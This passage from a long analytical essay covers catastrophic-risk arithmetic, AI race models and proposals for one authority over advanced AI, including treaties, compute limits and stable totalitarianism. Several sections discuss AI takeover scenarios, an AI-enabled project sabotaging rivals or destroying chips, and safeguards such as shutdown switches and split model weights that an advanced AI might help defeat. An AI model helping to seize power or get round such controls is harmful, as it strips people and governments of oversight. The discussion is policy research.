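If *p* is 0.1%, the total risk is about 1% a year with ten actors and more than 99.99% with ten thousand. To keep the total at 1% with ten thousand actors, *p* would have to fall to about one in a million. Bostrom notes in a footnote that as the number of independent actors grows, the chance that one of them acts tends towards certainty. The actors need not be malicious. If many well-meaning scientists each judge whether to publish a dangerous result, whether it gets published depends on the one who most underestimates the danger.

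Risk also accumulates over time. If each of ten actors has a 0.1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so within a century is about 63%. With a single actor, it is 9.5%. Bostrom suggests that a global institution might keep nuclear weapons as a precaution against cheats. An institution that did the same with a black-ball technology would have no rivals, but it could still cause a catastrophe by mistake, and it would need to be much more reliable than 99.9% a year.

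For AI, the right value of *N* is hard to determine. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that found 72 programmes working towards AGI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If each programme had a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the combined risk would be about 7% a year. *N* would be smaller if it counted only the few programmes that could afford to build the most advanced systems, but it might run to millions for a dangerous model that anybody can download.

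The total risk depends heavily on whether actors are independent. Suppose that *p* still averages 0.1%, but only because a crisis in one year out of a hundred gives every actor a 10% chance of causing disaster, and in all other years the chance is zero. With ten thousand actors, the total risk is then about 1% a year, instead of near certainty. Safety standards, common suppliers and shared laws all create links between actors that the simple formula leaves out. But correlation also makes many attacks in the same year more likely. In the "easy nukes" case, it takes hundreds of separate attacks to devastate civilisation. Independent actors would average ten attacks a year and practically never reach a hundred, while the crisis year would bring about a thousand. Bostrom expects imitation of this kind, because the first attack would give other people the idea.

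Another objection is that hardly anyone wants mass destruction. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would attempt it regardless of punishment, or over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. He gives no data for this figure, although he points out that Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons. If the true figure is one in a billion, eight people would attempt it. Eight people with easily made nuclear bombs could not devastate civilisation as Bostrom defines it, but one person with a sufficiently deadly pathogen could. The objection is therefore good only against moderately destructive technologies.

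Better defences also reduce *p*. If they stopped 99.9% of attempts, the total annual risk from ten thousand actors, each with a *p* of 0.1%, would fall from near certainty to 1%. Three independent layers of defence, such as controls on DNA orders, early detection of outbreaks and fast vaccines, would achieve this if each stopped 90% of attempts. The arithmetic is the same whether police arrest the attacker or a vaccine stops the virus, so it gives no reason to prefer surveillance.

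Nielsen makes the related point that a technology's danger depends on what else exists when it arrives. Fire, for example, is much less dangerous in a city that has fire-resistant materials, fire brigades and building laws. Bostrom agrees that a vulnerability can close once protection becomes affordable, but thinks some weapons may never have an adequate defence and others may arrive years before theirs. Neither writer can show how often defences will be missing or late. Nielsen doubts that anyone could test the hypothesis in the usual sense, because it concerns all possible future technologies.

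### Traps that need no villain

Multipolar traps, unlike Type-1 dangers, do not require a few people with terrible motives. In the blog essay *Meditations on Moloch*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2014) collects fourteen examples of how a group can end up in a situation that no member wants. In one, rats on an island make art until their population outgrows the food supply. Rats that give up art to look for food then leave more offspring, and after some generations no rat makes art. Similarly, factory owners who would like to pay better wages risk losing business to competitors who charge less.

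Each of these competitions rewards one thing, such as profit or survival, and lets competitors get more of it by sacrificing something else they value. Those who make the sacrifice prosper, and the rest must copy them or disappear. Competitors end up in about the same relative positions as before, but without the thing they sacrificed.

Alexander thinks four things have kept life from getting this bad everywhere. Resources are temporarily plentiful, in what the economist Robin Hanson calls the "dream time". Physical limits restrain cruelty and growth, because even slaves must eat and sleep. Firms need willing workers and customers, and politicians need votes. People also coordinate through laws, customs and institutions. Technology threatens the first three. Machines that can copy themselves could use up any surplus, machines do not need sleep, and a firm staffed by robots does not have to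 please workers. Kulveit and colleagues develop the point about workers in their account of gradual disempowerment.

Coordination is the only remaining option, and it has to cover everyone, because a country that escaped the traps under an authoritarian ruler would probably lose to foreign competitors that had not given anything up. Alexander hopes for a "Gardener", an entity powerful enough to end the competition and devoted to human values. He does not regard human rulers as an easy answer and describes the choice between failed coordination and tyranny as a really hard problem.

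The weak part of this argument is the step from needing coordination to needing a single coordinator. Alexander's own list of institutions that keep people out of traps includes guilds, friendships, religions and students who shun cheats, none of which has global control. He also describes how governments fall into traps themselves, for example when politicians keep wasteful subsidies to please donors.

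*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, objects that the essay appears to assume complete selfishness, and that assuming 95% selfishness instead would make the outlook much better. If this means that people count a loss to others at 5% of an equal loss to themselves, they will refuse any gain that causes others a loss more than twenty times as large. This would stop a sane developer from knowingly risking billions of lives for an ordinary profit. It would help less in a winner-take-all race, because a single developer who cares about nobody else could still win, and developers may sincerely believe that their rivals are more dangerous than they are themselves.

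### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model this worry about AI mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Because a team can gain at most one point by abandoning safety, the race depends more on skill and less on recklessness as *μ* increases.

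A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety *s* by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more than losing to an equally careful rival. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*.

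The next table applies the model's formulas to a race in which *μ* = 2.

| Chance of disaster | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity usually increase the danger. Surprisingly, so does knowing the teams' positions in the race. A leader who can see that a rival is close behind cuts safety to stay in front, while a team that knows nothing about its position has less reason to. But when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams cut safety and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. At *μ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams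 and 4.0% with five.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams, building trust and sharing technology. They do not call for a world authority, and their figures do not show that one is necessary, since two sufficiently friendly teams can reach zero risk. The model's assumptions also favour monopoly. A single team would have no rivals, so it would lose nothing by taking every precaution, and the model does not account for what the winner does with its power. It therefore cannot show whether a monopoly is safer overall.

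The model also assumes that the slightest lead guarantees victory. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* drops that assumption and finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead matters more. In its model, states that learn they are far apart compete less, while those that learn they are close cut corners on safety. The warning about knowledge therefore should not be extended to every race, which matters for proposals to have rivals inspect each other's AI projects.

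How the trailing side behaves is less clear. In the model of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, holds back from using a risky technology unless it catches up. By contrast, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that human participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often. Participants also responded to their opponent's choice in the previous round. The experiment concerned development, not deployment, and its participants were not governments, but it suggests that the danger comes partly from competition and not just from a taste for risk.

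*Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the usual claim of people who favour racing that states face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. The paper argues that racing raises the risk of catastrophe for the racer too, that its rewards may be smaller than they look, and that it makes the opponent more likely to race. If so, a well-informed government would hold back out of self-interest, without a superior power forcing it to. This depends on leaders believing the danger is real. In the Intelligence Rising games, many players knew the risks well and still never delayed a finished system.

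### Targeted measures and new enemies

If people could tell which technologies are dangerous, they might not need general protection. Bostrom himself recommends some narrow measures in biology. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed a synthesis machine, and laboratories could check the backgrounds of staff who do certain experiments. These measures work best while a technology is new and only specialists with rare equipment can use it. Bostrom warns that the protection may be temporary and covers only some cases. Still, a series of temporary measures may be enough if new defences keep arriving in time.

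In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, objects that the urn metaphor makes invention look random. He argues that engineers build on what already exists, so researchers could map possible technologies and their connections, identify the dangerous ones (the black balls) in advance, and avoid developing them. A good mechanic knows roughly what a car's thousands of parts do and which are likely to fail, and Ćirković wants to extend this approach to technology as a whole. Some critics think such a map is impossible, but he replies that experts have often been wrong about what was impossible.

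A map of black balls would also help anyone looking for a black ball. Nielsen describes how the bomb designer Ted Taylor told a journalist that a crude nuclear weapon could be very simple, but refused to explain further. Another physicist read the interview and worked out a design. Nielsen also thinks that early warnings about AI encouraged several ambitious people to found what are now leading AI companies. Mapping could make control more precise, but whoever kept the map would need to guard it, and somebody would still have to enforce a ban on the technologies it marked.

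Ćirković's other objection is that control on this scale could create the enemies it is meant to stop. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye, an astrophysicist, sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity, and invites aliens to invade. Ćirković suggests that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual. He therefore argues that governments should oppose totalitarian movements and avoid building tools that such movements could use.

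A novel is not evidence of how often this happens, and Ćirković gives no estimate. Bostrom's reasoning about halving the residual also implies that doubling it would raise the Type-1 risk only modestly. But Ye was dangerous because she had access to a powerful transmitter, not because there were many people like her. A surveillance state that embittered its own scientists and officials could therefore do far more harm than one would expect from the number of enemies it made.

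Nielsen calls Bostrom's remedy extreme and suspects there are other ways out, but he also asks whether surveillance could be designed to protect liberty. He is surprised at how little harm Apple and Google seem to have done to individuals, given that they know more about their users than the Stasi knew about most East Germans. He proposes research into "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it stops catastrophic acts and leaves other freedoms intact. He is encouraged that past systems rarely had outside oversight, effective competition or operators with differing motives, because this leaves obvious improvements to try. Bostrom suggests something similar, a system that operates only when several independent parties agree. This would make abuse harder, but any one party could delay a response, and in Bostrom's worst case there would be only hours to act.

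## Proposals for one authority over advanced AI

Writers on AI describe four ways one authority could gain global control. The first project to build AGI might end up running the world without anyone planning it. Several governments might build AGI together and keep others from building it separately. States might ban superintelligence and set up a body to enforce the ban. Or one state, alliance or laboratory might get so far ahead that it can stop everyone else.

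Not all of these authorities would be world governments. A world government makes binding decisions for everyone on most matters that national governments handle now, such as taxes, armies and territory. A body that can only forbid certain uses of computers has global power over only one technology.

| Route | Who would decide | What they would control | World government? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI project that takes over by default | The project's governing board | Potentially everything | Yes, in effect |
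| Joint international project | Member states, by weighted vote | The most advanced AI | Not at first, but it could become one |
| International ban | The United States and China | Large training runs, AI chips and some research | No |
| Dominance by one state, alliance or laboratory | The winner | Whatever the winner chooses | Only if the winner chooses to govern |

### An AGI project that becomes a government

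Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains how the first route could work. It assumes that developers can align AGI, so that it does what they intend. They must then decide what it should obey. They would probably write a constitution describing how the AI should behave, but somebody would have to interpret and amend it. The obvious candidate is the project's governing board, which would then control the AGI and its successors.

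If AGI sets off a large enough intelligence explosion, superintelligence soon follows. Unless other states intervene quickly, the project gains a decisive strategic advantage. It might automate more than 99% of the economy, disarm other militaries without bloodshed and sabotage rival projects, although Forethought calls these examples speculative. The board could still give power back, for instance by publishing the model or handing it to political leaders, but nobody could force it to.

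The likelihood of an accidental world government depends on how fast the intelligence explosion is, how long it lasts, and how far the project can carry it through without outside help. If the project needed new chips from abroad every few months, its suppliers could stop it. Forethought considers an intelligence explosion fairly likely, but claims only that present evidence cannot rule out a very fast, sustained and concentrated one. That possibility is a good reason to prepare for an accidental world government, but it is not enough reason to expect one.

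Of the possible builders of AGI, a private company is the least likely to end up ruling, because its government has far more force, can monitor it and can take it over. No higher authority could take over a government project, but other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking components until it shared its technology. A consortium of governments would be harder to resist because it would have more military power, might include the whole chip supply chain, and would leave fewer hostile countries outside.

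Forethought still favours a consortium if this scenario is a serious possibility. Its recommendations therefore make an accidental world government somewhat more likely in order to make it better governed. Forethought holds these recommendations weakly, published them as unfinished work, and does not claim they are right all things considered.

Forethought argues for government leadership because nobody designed or tested company boards for political power. A private AGI might answer to a chief executive, who could become a dictator. If the board kept control, power would still rest with the largest shareholders. Forethought also expects the government to take over a private project anyway, in haste and without foreign partners. Including several governments gives more people a stake in the result and reduces the risk of autocracy, because if one government turns authoritarian, the others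 can oppose it.

Choosing a coalition of democracies over a body representing all countries is more controversial. Forethought doubts that the United States would give up enough power for a global democracy, and fears that pushing for one could lead the country to act alone. It also cites a survey in 24 countries in which 64% of respondents approved of military rule or government by a strong leader, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join an AGI project.

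Forethought also argues that including everyone would add little over the long term. Most beings that matter morally are future people, animals or digital minds, and neither arrangement would represent them. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is also an increase of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one more. This comparison treats every tenfold increase as equally valuable, which makes sense if the aim is a variety of moral views and additional people mostly repeat views already present. But if every person has an equal claim to a vote, the last step matters most, because it brings in more than seven billion people.

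The project's charter should be temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after a set number of years. People know too little now to design a good world government, and they could do better later with the help of AGI. But by then the project might be strong enough to ignore the agreement.

Forethought proposes that each member's voting power be fixed and weighted. If votes followed population, a country could gain power by rapidly creating digital citizens, or by raising children with artificial wombs and robots. If each country had one vote, about a hundred small countries would each have at least a hundred times as much voting power per person as the United States. The United States would also be less willing to join under that system.

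Forethought admits that fixed voting weights could eventually become very unfair. If two countries start with equal populations and equal votes, and one then grows tenfold, each of its citizens will have a tenth of the voting power of a citizen of the other. Renegotiating the weights would correct this, but countries that expected the new weights to follow population would have a reason to grow their populations as fast as possible before the talks.

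Countries outside the project should receive major benefits and credible guarantees of their sovereignty. Otherwise, the prospect of a foreign world government could drive them to steal the models, neglect safety to catch up, or attack. Forethought would still give authoritarian countries little formal power, so they would have to trust a guarantee from a project that might soon be able to break it. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising also found this problem hard to solve.

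### Intelsat and a joint project

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) uses the satellite organization Intelsat as its precedent. In 1962 the United States founded COMSAT, a private company under partial government influence, to create a global communications satellite system with other countries. In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements that established Intelsat. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

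Votes depended on expected use of the system, which gave the United States about 60%. New members could dilute this share, but never below 50.5%, so the United States always had a veto. However, fourteen kinds of important decision required its votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after sixty days of deadlock, so the Europeans could only delay them. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

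The United States promised to renegotiate Intelsat's terms in return for favourable initial ones, and it kept the promise. The definitive agreements of 1973 capped the US vote at 40%, took management away from COMSAT and allowed regional systems. Intelsat later lost business to those systems and to fibre-optic cables, and its members privatised it in 2001.

This is evidence that a leading state will share control of a strategic technology and later accept a smaller share. But in 1964 the Americans expected their technological lead to shrink, so they were giving up influence they expected to lose anyway. An intelligence explosion could instead keep widening the leader's advantage until the renegotiation. Forethought acknowledges that the United States might then be less willing to accept a smaller share, and it leaves open whether any mechanism could hold a member to its commitments once it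 had gained a decisive strategic advantage.

AGI would also matter more to armies than communications satellites did, which makes sharing it harder. But the United States needs its allies more this time. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes machines that chip factories cannot do without. This gives the allies more bargaining power, although it could also slow negotiations.

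Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases a detailed plan on the precedent. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, together with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to chipmaking. China could join later as an ordinary member, and Taiwan would not be a founder, to make that more likely. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and eventually superintelligence.

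Members would need the project's permission to train any model with more than 10^27 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations used in training, and would have to show that the model could not meaningfully automate AI research. Non-members that stayed below the limit and did not attack members would receive a share of the profits, access to some models and promises to respect their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade. The project would thus have close to a worldwide monopoly on AGI, enforced mainly through trade.

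The United States would own 52% of the project and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, and new investors could buy the remaining 23%. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model and what limits to put on its constitution, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

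The allies would have less protection than these numbers suggest. Companies could buy shares but could not vote. If companies bought the whole 23%, and the project counted only the shares that countries held, the United States would have 52 of the 77 votes, or 67.5%, which is just over two-thirds. The only remaining check would be the requirement that six of the nine founders agree, which the voting clause in Forethought's draft treaty omits.

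The plan also has physical safeguards against an American takeover. Half of the project's computing capacity would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches to shut down the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt each model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and divide them among the founders, so that using them required the consent of two-thirds. These measures would work only until somebody copied the decrypted weights or disabled the switches. An advanced AI under one government's control might help it do both, so the allies would have to use their veto early, before they could be sure they needed it.

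Forethought tentatively prefers this project to the alternatives it considers realistic. An American government project would restrain the United States less. Regulated private companies would concentrate power less, but they would compete more, leaving less time to deal with misalignment. A United Nations project would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but harder to achieve. Forethought also wants governments to fund training runs three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, to build a lead that would let the project proceed more cautiously later. This would bring AGI sooner, and the plan works only if the project does gain a lead and its members slow down when they reach the dangerous stage.

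### Open shareholding instead of a new institution

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes leaving AGI to companies but letting people and governments worldwide buy shares in them. The host country, probably the United States, would regulate the companies and could stop them from releasing unsafe products. It would also promise not to nationalise them or force foreign shareholders to sell. Bostrom regards this as an improved version of the present system. He does not say whether there should be one AGI company or several. The proposal resembles a central authority only in the version with a single company, whose competitors the host government would help to suppress or merge.

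The proposal relies on property law, which is older and better tested than any new AGI agency would be. Investors in many countries, including influential people in rival states, would lose money if a government seized or sabotaged the company. The proposal also wouldn't require countries to negotiate a treaty first.

Bostrom also argues that a company of this kind would be more inclusive than a national project. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone owns the same amount, to 1, where one person owns everything. Bostrom estimates that worldwide share ownership has a coefficient of perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. An American government project would have a coefficient of about 0.96, even if all Americans had equal stakes, because the 96% of people who live elsewhere would have none.

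But the public could own most of the company without controlling it. In Bostrom's example, some shares carry one vote and others carry 1,000, and the company can reserve the 1,000-vote shares for founders and other key parties. If founders held 1% of all shares, each with 1,000 votes, and the public held the rest, each with one vote, the founders would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom offers the numbers only as an illustration and wants votes to be widely spread, but the model does not guarantee that they will be.

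The host government is the other weak point, since it has the strongest temptation and the most power to take over the company. Bostrom suggests treaties, public pledges and data centres abroad that other governments could seize if the United States broke its word. He also concedes that ordinary regulation would be too slow during an intelligence explosion, when the company and government might have to work so closely that they became partners. Foreign investors would then own part of something much like an American national project. Bostrom thinks China may build its own AGI anyway, but that foreign shareholding might make rivals feel less urgency to compete.

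Forethought and Bostrom disagree mainly about which institution is more likely to survive an organisation suddenly gaining power. Forethought trusts democratic governments more because people designed them to hold political power, while Bostrom trusts corporate law more because so many powerful people already depend on it. Neither institution has had to restrain an organisation with a decisive strategic advantage, so their records are weak evidence of how either would perform.

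### A ban with inspectors

Governments could also agree that nobody should build superintelligence for now. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a complete treaty to that effect in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. The 2026 conference version of the paper presents the treaty as one way to implement such a ban.

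The treaty limits the amount of computation that developers may use.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Only with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take roughly a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. The ban would cover some models that already existed when Scher and colleagues wrote, such as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. Forethought's limit of 10^27 is a thousand times higher because its project is meant to build AGI under supervision, while MIRI's treaty is meant to stop development well before AGI.

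Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s into registered facilities. Inspectors would work on site, using cameras and measurements of power use, and would track new chips from the factory onwards. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each monitored training run. Connecting chips with slow cables could also help, because it lets them run existing models but makes it hard to train new ones. Scher and colleagues expect data centres with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about those with 1,000, and think those with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. The treaty relies heavily on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to find the smaller sites, and member states would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum.

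Limits on computation would not be enough if researchers kept finding more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10^22 operations could produce what takes 10^24 today. The treaty would then permit anyone with sixteen chips to do in a week, without approval, what it had originally banned. The treaty would therefore also ban some research on training methods and chip design. Officials would interview AI researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff.

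This is much narrower than the surveillance of everyone in Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon. But if the research ban failed, ordinary computers could eventually become dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor them and think it would be wrong to try.

The treaty would create a technical body to run the system and an Executive Council to govern it. At first, the Council's only members would be the United States and China, which would make the rules on this technology for the whole world. Both would have to agree to any decision, and they could add members. Other countries could suggest amendments, but the Council could reject them, and any it approved would take effect without those countries' consent.

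The two governments could not easily enforce the rules against each other. Inspecting a suspicious site at short notice requires the Council's consensus, so unless the Council has other rules for cases about its own members, either government could block an inspection on its own territory. Each would then have to rely on its own intelligence agencies and on the treaty's provision for force.

That provision allows any member to take "Protective Actions" against a country, including one that never signed, if the member has credible evidence that the country is trying to build superintelligence. The member would normally try sanctions and diplomacy first, but could then sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb data centres. It would have to publish its reasons and stop once the danger had passed, and it could not annex territory or use the action as a pretext to overthrow a government. The other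 members would promise not to retaliate, but a country that had not signed would have made no such promise and might have nuclear weapons.

A member may leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, and other states could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence. This stops governments from simply abandoning the ban when they most want to, but it also means they cannot really withdraw their consent.

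The treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have years of proven success, experts agree that their methods work, strong controls on misuse are in place, and a cautious, globally monitored project is ready to continue the work. They leave the exact conditions open. Since any change requires consensus, either the United States or China could keep the ban in force even if everyone else wanted to end it.

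Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse centralised chips, monitored training and lists of researchers for authoritarian purposes. They reply that the present course is more dangerous, because if a private company aligned a superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control it. This is a good reason to prefer the ban to an unregulated race, but a weaker reason to prefer it to the other arrangements in this section, which also try to prevent control by a handful of people. The ban's advantage over those arrangements is that nobody would have a superintelligence to misuse.

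In late 2025, Scher and colleagues thought the treaty would work if governments adopted it at once, but they saw no political will to do so. They also warned that delay would make it harder to enforce. Once AI systems can do much of the research that improves AI, inspectors have to check what existing models are doing, as well as whether anyone is training new ones. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought models were not obviously capable of doing that much of the research. More capable models have since made that judgement doubtful, so a treaty signed now would probably need more intrusive inspections.

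### Winning the race

A state or alliance might also gain global power over AI by outpacing its rivals. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed an "entente" of democracies. Its members would develop AI quickly, protect their supply chains and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from their adversaries. They would use their lead to gain military superiority, and would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported them. Amodei hoped that even hostile governments would eventually prefer this bargain to continued competition. Scher and colleagues classify the proposal as a plan to race ahead while slowing opponents.

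Other countries would keep their own laws and rulers under the entente, so it would not be a world government. But an alliance that nobody could resist could demand more later, and only its own voters, courts and allies could restrain it. The plan also gives a rival a reason to attack before it falls too far behind, as trailing blocs did in some of the Intelligence Rising games.

Amodei has since written more about how the winners might abuse AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he still wanted to deny China advanced chips and to let democracies use AI for defence. But he also listed democratic governments and AI companies such as his own among those who might use AI to seize power, and argued that democracies should never use it for mass surveillance or propaganda against their own people. He wrote more about how the winners should behave than about how anyone could enforce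 this once they had won.

A single laboratory could try something similar without an alliance. Yudkowsky uses the term "pivotal act" for an action that would remove the danger from everyone else's AGI, even if others were still willing to build it. His standard illustration is an AI that destroys all the world's advanced AI chips, though he does not present this as an actual plan. A laboratory that did this only once would not be governing the world, but because people can make new chips, the laboratory would have to repeat the act or keep watch indefinitely. It would then resemble Tegmark's Gatekeeper, a permanent authority with one task.

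Andrew Critch, who co-wrote the taxonomy of extinction scenarios, objected in a 2022 essay to laboratories that plan such acts. He agreed that the world may need to stop dangerous AGI projects, but not that one laboratory should prepare to stop them by force. He argued that such a plan gives the laboratory's competitors reason to distrust it and makes conflict more likely. It also damages trust among the laboratory's own staff, who know that their colleagues are willing to impose their will on the world. Critch preferred to reach the same result through many institutions, for example by showing governments the dangers and having them regulate AI hardware.

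In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, more enmity between teams usually makes disaster more likely, which supports the point about competitors. A team that expects the winner to destroy its work has good reason for enmity. Critch's alternative also has a drawback, since governments may not act in time. Someone certain that they won't might still think a pivotal act worth the risk. MIRI's treaty falls between the two positions. It permits states to destroy AI chips as a last resort, but under published rules, so other governments would know in advance what would provoke an attack.

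## Why a single authority is also counted as a catastrophe

An authority that can stop anyone from building dangerous AI has to be stronger than the governments and companies it restrains. If a tyrant gained control of it, those governments and companies might be unable to take it back. Some writers therefore count a world authority among the catastrophes to prevent. They usually fear stable totalitarianism. *Stable totalitarianism*, published by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes this as a totalitarian regime that lasts for many millennia or even for ever. A totalitarian regime is an autocracy that demands the complete submission of everyone it rules. Such a regime can do enormous harm even in a few years. The Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's people during its four-year rule.

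### Why past tyrannies ended

In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter in a book edited by Bostrom and Ćirković, the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether a totalitarian world government could last. The main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century did not last. Hitler's survived less than thirteen years and ended in military defeat. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao died, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives. In draft extracts on Econlib (2005), Caplan asks whether such regimes are short-lived by nature or the world was lucky.

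Caplan's answer depends on succession. Myron Rush wrote in *The Khrushchev Succession Problem* that every personal dictatorship is certain to face a succession crisis some day. Caplan thinks the heirs of Stalin and Mao lacked the founders' conviction, partly because they could look abroad. A totalitarian state with freer and richer rivals has to let its future leaders learn from them, or it falls dangerously behind. But what these leaders learn demoralises them, and they relax the regime once in charge. Rivals can also defeat a tyranny in war, and they give disillusioned citizens somewhere to defect to.

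A world state would have no rivals. Caplan concludes that the main political danger is movement towards world government, and that the main technological danger is anything that helps with succession, such as a drug that greatly extended a dictator's life. In another passage, also published by Econlib, he suggests that a regime might use genetic tests to exclude people with unwelcome political leanings. Genes explain only part of why people's politics differ, so such tests would miss many dissidents. A secure regime might still be brutal. *The totalitarian threat* attributes over 100 million civilian deaths to totalitarian governments, but holds that they needed only a small part of their brutality to keep power and used most of it to turn ordinary people into willing servants of the state.

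There are too few historical cases to test this explanation properly. The Kim family has ruled North Korea for more than 76 years and through two successions, next to a much richer South Korea. This supports Caplan's fear that a tyranny can learn to survive, but it also suggests that a prosperous neighbour is not enough to bring one down. *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6* includes a question from a reader who mentions another possible cause of the Soviet collapse, nationalism in the smaller states of Moscow's empire. A world state would still contain nations, so it might have the same weakness even without foreign rivals.

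Caplan expects that a world government would arise from fear. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* summarises his chapter, saying he sees fascism and communism as movements that believed the world faced a grave danger which only great sacrifices and total control could overcome. A terrorist who could engineer a pandemic might inspire a similar movement. Caplan wants people to protect individual liberty, publicise what past totalitarian regimes did, and oppose merging nation states into larger unions. He also thinks the history of totalitarianism shows that inaction is underrated, since many countries that "did nothing" about poverty grew rich anyway. But a government that wrongly does nothing about poverty can change its policy later, which is impossible if inaction leads to extinction.

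In a passage that Econlib (2008) reproduces, Caplan gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He admits that this involves guesswork. Spread evenly, it amounts to about 0.5% per century. The later 80,000 Hours profile puts the risk over roughly the next century at below 1%, so the two estimates are closer than they look, although they define the outcome slightly differently. The 80,000 Hours estimate depends heavily on the assumption that a dictator who had the necessary technology and tried to entrench a regime permanently would have a 5% chance of succeeding. If that chance were 50%, the same calculation would give a total risk of up to 10%.

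Caplan warns that uniting the world against threats to humanity may itself be "the greater threat". This was easy for him to say in 2008 because he thought most of the other threats were tiny. Nuclear war was the only danger in the book that worried him, and he doubted that any of the others, including AI, was more likely to kill him than air travel. Someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 10% could accept everything Caplan says about tyranny and still prefer a world authority.

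### How AI could make an institution permanent

Caplan's argument leaves a gap, because even a world state without rivals would have to pass power from one generation to the next. AI might fill that gap. Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, listed lock-in among the weakest parts of his case that this century could shape the very long-term future. He had no in-depth technical report to support it, only informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. Riedel later wrote a fuller argument with Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman. Their *AGI and lock-in* (2022) argues that AGI would make it technologically feasible to build institutions that competently pursue almost any set of aims for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

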